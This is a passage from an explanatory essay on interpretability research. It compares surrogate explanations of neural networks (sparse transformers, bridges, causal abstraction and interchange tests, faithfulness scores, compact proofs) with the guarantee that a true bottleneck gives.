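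This result is strange for a surrogate, because formulas that copied the compressed layers perfectly would hurt performance exactly as much as compression alone. Since they hurt it much less, they must compute something else. Perhaps short formulas give less extreme outputs when earlier replacements have already distorted their inputs.

The table also covers the easiest cases, because Tan and colleagues began with the layers whose replacement did the least harm on separate validation text. These were all in the middle of the network. In the second layer, the formulas raised validation perplexity by 1,982, while compression alone raised it by only 4.8, so the formulas caused nearly all of the harm there.

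Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the remaining weights after the replacement to recover some of the loss. This would probably give a better hybrid, but the other layers could learn to compute what the missing layer did, using information from the skip connection. The output would then depend less on the formulas, even as the score improved.

### Networks with few connections

A more thorough approach is to replace the entire network with one that people can read throughout. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training update, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, ending with about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

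A zero weight gives the same kind of guarantee as a bottleneck, because it removes the connection for every input. If no chain of connections links a quantity to the output, that quantity can't affect the output, and anyone can check this by reading the weights.

Gao and colleagues compared these models with dense ones, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, on 20 small tasks. One task was to decide whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or double quote mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar overall loss. The quote-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects the opening quote mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies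 the type to the end of the text.

But such a circuit is also a surrogate, and it can misrepresent even the sparse network it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and found that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's. In one task, the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used to search for circuits always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

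Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the target. Many of them failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut those circuits used. The search even found a circuit of about 30 units for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

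Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. Part of the problem may be that Drori set unused units to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the circuit search by testing one weight at a time. They delete the weight, ask a language model to write a short rule for when the deletion matters, and check the rule on new text. Of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% passed a strict version of this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make the network itself more readable, although the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

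The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. According to Barez and colleagues, keeping sparse models interpretable is still difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Walrus, the fluid model, has 1.3 billion.

### Bridges to an existing model

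Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie a sparse model to a dense one that already existed. They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training pursues four goals:

- The sparse model predicts the next token well by itself.
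- The encoders and decoders convert activations accurately.
- When the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the final predictions match the dense model's.
- When the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over, the predictions match as well.

This ties the two models together much more closely than matching final outputs would, because the sparse model must itself compute activations that correspond to the dense model's before every layer.

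The sparse model can still take a different route, because it has skip connections too. In the Boolean example with inputs a to d, intermediate results e to h and output i, a sparse model could compute e to h and carry them along for the decoder, but compute i directly from a to d. The bridges wouldn't prevent this, but the pressure to save connections makes it unlikely here, since the direct route needs four units and the two-step route needs one.

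Training also leaves most combinations of the two models untested, because it covers only those that switch once between the models. A four-layer model has eight attention and feed-forward sublayers, and choosing the dense or sparse version of each gives 2⁸, or 256, combinations.

Gao and colleagues used steering to test whether the sparse model's variables matter in the dense model. They picked a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quote mark. For a prompt with a double quote mark, they calculated how the channel's activation would differ if the mark were single, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

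These edits were never larger than the difference between two ordinary prompts, so they are better evidence than edits that force a network into unusual states. They show that the dense model responds to two directions found through the sparse model. But the dense model may use many more connections to work out the type of quote mark, and it may hold other copies of the answer.

Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and there are two further reasons for caution. Both edits came late in a four-layer model, before its last attention layer and its last feed-forward layer, where a direction can affect the output almost directly. Training had already rewarded the decoders for producing activations that lead the dense model to the right prediction, so some success was to be expected.

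### Sparsity added after training

Some researchers make the trained network itself sparser instead of training a second model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added gates to the attention layers of two language models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-weight OLMo-7B. Each gate controls whether information can pass from one token to another. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value.

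In OLMo, only 0.44% of the connections between tokens stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits also became simpler. Before the change, it took 61 attention heads to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task, and afterward it took nine.

The mechanism changed even though the loss was nearly equal. Draye and colleagues ranked GPT-2's attention heads by importance on two tasks, and only 40–50% of the top heads were the same before and after the change. For connections between individual tokens, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They state that preserving the original circuit is not their goal. The gates also depend on the input, so a connection that stays closed on every test prompt could open on another.

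Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights by approximating a weight matrix W with a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. An input vector h then passes through intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs.

For a single matrix W, the error on an input h is h(W − AB). Since W − AB is fixed, the length of the error is at most the length of h times the largest factor by which W − AB stretches any vector. This bound holds even for untested inputs, whereas a surrogate fitted only to examples has no such bound.

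In practice, the errors it allows are large. Yan and colleagues approximated a GPT-2 matrix W as a product AB, using a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original. When they fitted A and B to the weights alone, W − AB was 37% as large as W, so for inputs in random directions the error would typically be 37% as long as the correct output. When they fitted A and B to the activations that normally reach the matrix, the model predicted text better, but the figure rose to 42%, which weakened the assurance about unfamiliar inputs.

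The link to the original weakens further when the method covers the whole network. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, its loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, but this step trains the model to predict text, not to match the original weights. They also score each circuit as a share of the replacement's performance, so a perfect score means that the circuit accounts for the replacement, which may work differently from GPT-2.

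The intermediate units that Yan and colleagues call "bottleneck units" do not together form a narrow channel. In one of their experiments, each feed-forward output matrix has about 767 of these units, nearly as many as the 768 components in GPT-2's activation vectors. The skip connections also remain in place.

Giving a trained weather model a real bottleneck would take a more drastic change. A researcher would have to cut every path at some depth, including the skip connections, leave a few numbers as the only link, and retrain until the forecasts recovered. The guarantee would then hold, but retraining would have to move whatever the cut paths used to carry into those few numbers, so the finished model could reach its forecasts quite differently from the original.

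## Which tests bring a surrogate closest to a bottleneck's guarantee?

Researchers who want to explain an existing network without rebuilding it must rely on tests of the surrogate. These tests differ greatly in strength, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on held-out data | A surrogate that only memorised the examples it was fitted to | Different behaviour in other conditions; a different mechanism |
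| Same outputs in new conditions | A match that depends on the range of the fitting data | Conditions nobody tried; a different mechanism |
| Same outputs with the error term removed | Unread information in the reconstruction error | Routes around the surrogate; a different mechanism |
| Same response to the same intervention | Mechanisms that agree only in ordinary runs | Interventions nobody tried; matches created by the test itself |
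| A proven bound over a set of inputs | Any exception in that set larger than the bound | Inputs outside the set; properties the bound doesn't cover |

Matching Jacobians falls between comparing outputs and intervening inside the network, because it compares responses to very small changes in the input.

Every test except the last relies on a sample. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) sets out how much a sample can establish. Suppose that each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and that the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score then lies within

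√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests. Even a perfectly known average can hide a serious failure, though. A surrogate that was wrong at every one of GraphCast's rare cyclone nodes could still have a true score of 0.9999. A bottleneck's guarantee has no such exceptions.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model counts as a correct high-level description of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition roughly as follows:

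τ(network run with intervention i) = simple model run with intervention ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's activations to the simple model's variables, and ω maps an intervention on the network to one on the simple model. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must give the same result as making the intervention given by ω on the simple model.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes the value of a variable from one input and inserts it while the network processes another. For example, if a receiving particle has mass 2, its neighbour has mass 3 and G is 1, the simple model computes the force, 6/r², and divides it by 2.

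1. At a separation of 1, the force is 6 and the acceleration is 3.
2. At a separation of 2, the force is 1.5.
3. Inserting the second force into the first run should give an acceleration of 0.75, a quarter of the original.
4. In the network, the researcher records the activations that supposedly carry the force at separation 2 and inserts them into the run at separation 1. If the simple model is right, the predicted acceleration falls from 3 to 0.75.

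If the receiver's own state is the same in both runs, swapping all 100 message components must reproduce the second run's prediction, whatever the components mean. The test is informative when the researcher swaps only the two directions that supposedly carry the force and leaves the other 98 alone. The reverse swap, which replaces those 98 and keeps the two, should leave the acceleration at 3. A network that averages two copies of the force would fail both tests, because swapping either copy alone lowers the acceleration only to 1.875. Together, the two swaps directly test whether only those two directions carry the force, at least for the inputs tried.

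The choice of runs matters too, because a network whose messages are accelerations would also pass the test with separations 1 and 2. Giving the receiver in the second run a mass of 4 distinguishes force messages from acceleration messages. The force in that run is then 3 and the acceleration 0.75. Inserting the force into the first run gives an acceleration of 3/2, or 1.5, whereas inserting the acceleration gives 0.75.

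Researchers can use a surrogate to choose what to swap and still read the result from the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an example where Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a transcoder's "Texas" feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A transcoder that misdescribed the model would tend to predict effects that don't appear, so a swap that has the predicted effect is better evidence than matching outputs.

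### What an interchange score means

The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. When the output is an acceleration, the researcher has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same. A high score supports the match on the pairs tested, but it doesn't establish an exact abstraction, as *PLOT* (2026) points out.

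The score also depends on how severe the swaps are. Asiaee tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images.

| Units kept | Score when each unit has a 10% chance of a swap | Score when each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The 256 that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
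| A random 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With mild swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify that the first version's true score is at least 0.90. With severe swaps, no simplified version reached that level. The random selection's 0.954 is more telling, because it looks like strong evidence for an explanation even though nobody had a reason for choosing those units. Asiaee notes that a certificate covers only the chosen score and kind of intervention, and can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

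An average score also doesn't show where a simple model fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by whether swaps between them work, then trains a classifier to predict a new input's group. For a particle network, this might show that the force formula holds except at close range, which is more useful than a single score of 0.9.

### When the mapping does the work

Neural networks rarely store a variable in a few separate units, so researchers usually learn a mapping from the activations to new coordinates and then swap the value of one coordinate. One method, distributed alignment search, trains the mapping on the test itself, adjusting it until swaps have the effects that the simple model predicts.

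Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that placing no limit on the mapping can make the test uninformative, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, which holds for any computer with finite precision. It also assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

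The mapping can act roughly like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the mapping can compute what the simple model would return after the swap and produce activations that make the network return it. In the particle example, the mapping itself could compute that the acceleration should fall to 0.75, even if the network never represents a force.

Experiments on untrained networks show that this is a practical problem. One small network had to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way (both pairs match, or neither does). With a flexible mapping, copies of the network with random weights scored over 80%, while guessing would score about 50%. In language models with random weights, an algorithm that works out who receives an object in a sentence scored 100%, so the same result in a trained model would not be evidence for that algorithm. Linear mappings,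 by contrast, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Untrained networks are an equally useful baseline for dictionaries, as the comparison with a random copy of GraphCast showed.

Flexible mappings failed for an algorithm that starts by storing a copy of the first object. Every mapping stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their mappings. They also stress that their theorem doesn't imply that anyone can learn the required mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

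Geiger and colleagues build their reply on that last point. They accept the permissive definition, because a mapping that gives full control over the output does answer questions about what would happen if a variable changed. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Their example is a four-input circuit that computes D₁, which records whether the first two inputs match, and D₂, the final answer worked out directly from all four. Only D₂ affects the output. Comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals whether the last two inputs match, so, with a suitable mapping, the circuit meets the permissive definition of implementing a method that checks each pair and then combines the results.

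According to Geiger and colleagues, an explanation should also predict what the system will do in unexamined cases, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to do this. For the particle network, a researcher could fit the mapping on separations from 1 to 3, then test it by swapping forces at a separation of 5 or with new masses. A lookup table would probably fail, while a direction the network uses should keep working wherever the network still predicts well. This reply is strong in practice, but it offers another test on a sample rather than a guarantee.

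Another way to avoid overfitting the mapping is to fix it beforehand. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by keeping some of the network's own units and swapping those same units in both models. However, this method may miss a variable that is spread over many units.

### False matches with linear mappings

Restricting the mapping to linear functions is the most common safeguard, but it isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false matches that join two unrelated directions. One separates the inputs but plays no part in the task, and the other changes the output.

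The particle network can illustrate this. The simulated particles also have a charge, which has no effect under gravity. Suppose that one activation, q, records whether the neighbour's charge is −1 or +1 and that nothing reads it, while another, f, holds the force. The researcher swaps the component along the diagonal between them, u = (1, 1)/√2. Both runs have a force of 6, but q is −1 in the first and +1 in the second:

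- Before the swap, the first run has (q, f) = (−1, 6).
- The second run's component along u is larger by 2/√2.
- Adding that difference along u gives (q, f) = (0, 7).

The force rises from 6 to 7, so charge appears to affect the acceleration. Swapping q alone would reveal that it has no effect.

Sutter and colleagues found such matches in real language models. In one case, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. The other case is more worrying because the match looked plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens. With a linear mapping, they found an apparent "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two directions involved, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and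 about 99.1% when they deleted random pairs of directions instead. This suggests that the model hardly needs the supposed variable, though the test isn't conclusive because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.

They also mapped how the output changes across the plane of the two directions. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controls the verb, each input lies in the region that produces its own output. In the false cases, the inputs differ along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changes along the other. A swap test should therefore come with a deletion test and a check that the inputs differ along the same direction that changes the output.

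### Scores that prefer the worse explanation

The wrong explanation can score better even without a learned mapping. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which keep some of a network's connections and replace the signals on the rest, for example with signals from another prompt. A standard faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full network's. They tested whether the circuit with the better score also reproduced more of the network's behaviour on new prompts, usually measured by agreement with the network's answers.

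They compared circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods, on four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Most of these mistakes were small, with the higher-ranked circuit on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse, or one or two prompts in 100. Some of the disagreement may arise because one measure uses all the output probabilities and the other uses only the answer. The mistakes could be much larger when the score came from replacing signals with zeros. For one method, the worse circuit then scored better in 42.9% of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

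Geng and colleagues attribute the misjudgments to the replaced signals, which put the remaining parts in unfamiliar conditions. They restored some of the original signals in 100 of the misjudged pairs, and in 96 they found a selection that made the score rank the better circuit higher, on new prompts as well. This supports their explanation, but the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would help to know how often it could also reverse a correct ranking. The same problem could affect a hybrid physics model. If a formula sends the node model messages unlike any in its training data, the hybrid's error partly measures how the node model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

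Sensible criteria can also contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for explanations that pick out or score the important inputs to a single prediction. Two of their criteria are sufficiency, which asks how much of the prediction survives when only the chosen inputs remain, and comprehensiveness, which asks how much it falls when they are removed. Suppose that a network predicts

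wind = max(a, b) + 0.5c

and that a, b and c are all 1, so the wind is 1.5. Keeping only a gives a wind of 1, while keeping only c gives 0.5, so a is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing a changes nothing, because b takes over, while removing c lowers the wind to 1. By comprehensiveness, c is better.

Neither criterion is wrong, but Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between them must be justified by the purpose of the explanation. Both matter for a comparison with a bottleneck, because the chosen variable must be enough to produce the output and must have no substitute.

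### Fitting the surrogate again

Repeating the fit is an easy way to find out how much of an explanation is arbitrary. Geng and colleagues ran each search method 30 times per task, with different random seeds and prompts. In one small network whose mechanism was already known, one method returned 30 different circuits, whose agreement with the network averaged 100.00%. The circuit for the known mechanism scored 99.93%. The 30 circuits may share most of their connections, but at most one can be exactly right, and we can't identify it from the score.

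A coarser description can be more repeatable. When the same method chose eight attention heads instead of hundreds of connections, 30 runs produced only four different circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski's repeated training showed that transcoders are closer to the unstable end of this range.

Agreement between runs isn't proof either. Every run has the same training objective, so a penalty that rewards skipping a step can produce the same false shortcut each time. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for finding arbitrary details than for confirming the details that recur.

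### Proofs that cover every input

Only a proof can match a bottleneck's validity on untested inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such proofs for very small transformers whose task is to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They use a simple mechanism, giving a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one and then copying the numbers they attend to.

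There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. That proves the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. One checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about the effect of their order. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check less directly. These are averages over 151 networks trained from different random seeds:

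| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify two of the network's matrices | 61.0% | 2²¹ |

The networks' true accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the most harm that every unexplained part could do. For example, removing the part of the attention that depends on a number's position left accuracy essentially unchanged, but a proof without a detailed account of this part must still allow for its worst effect.

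Such allowances add up quickly. Suppose a surrogate explains two of the 100 directions in a particle network's message, and each of the other 98 can change the acceleration by at most 0.01. If their effects are independent, the total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 0.98, more than the acceleration of 0.75 in the earlier example. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and with more layers the bound can become useless even when the actual errors are small.

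A good explanation does tighten the bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the same idea to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations. Proof length and bound tightness can therefore test an explanation, and a lookup table would do badly on this test. But five objects have only 120 rearrangements, so a network that combines two of them has only 14,400 possible inputs.

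Claims about larger networks have to be more modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend a finding about one input to a neighbourhood around it. Its exact method for the first layer checks every corner of that neighbourhood and is practical for up to 16 dimensions, or 65,536 corners. A neighbourhood in GraphCast's 512 activation dimensions would have about 10¹⁵⁴ corners. A faster method gives bounds that are still valid but may be looser.

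For the particle network, one useful bound can be calculated without a search. The summed message enters the node model through a single matrix of weights. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds perpendicular directions in the message and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. If all but two factors were zero, the other 98 directions could not affect the prediction on any input, and the network would have a two-component bottleneck even though it wasn't built with one. If the third-largest factor were 0.001 and the summed message never had a length above 50, those 98 directions could change the inputs to the node model's first layer by at most 0.05 in total length. As with any bottleneck, the researcher would still have to show that the two remaining components are forces.
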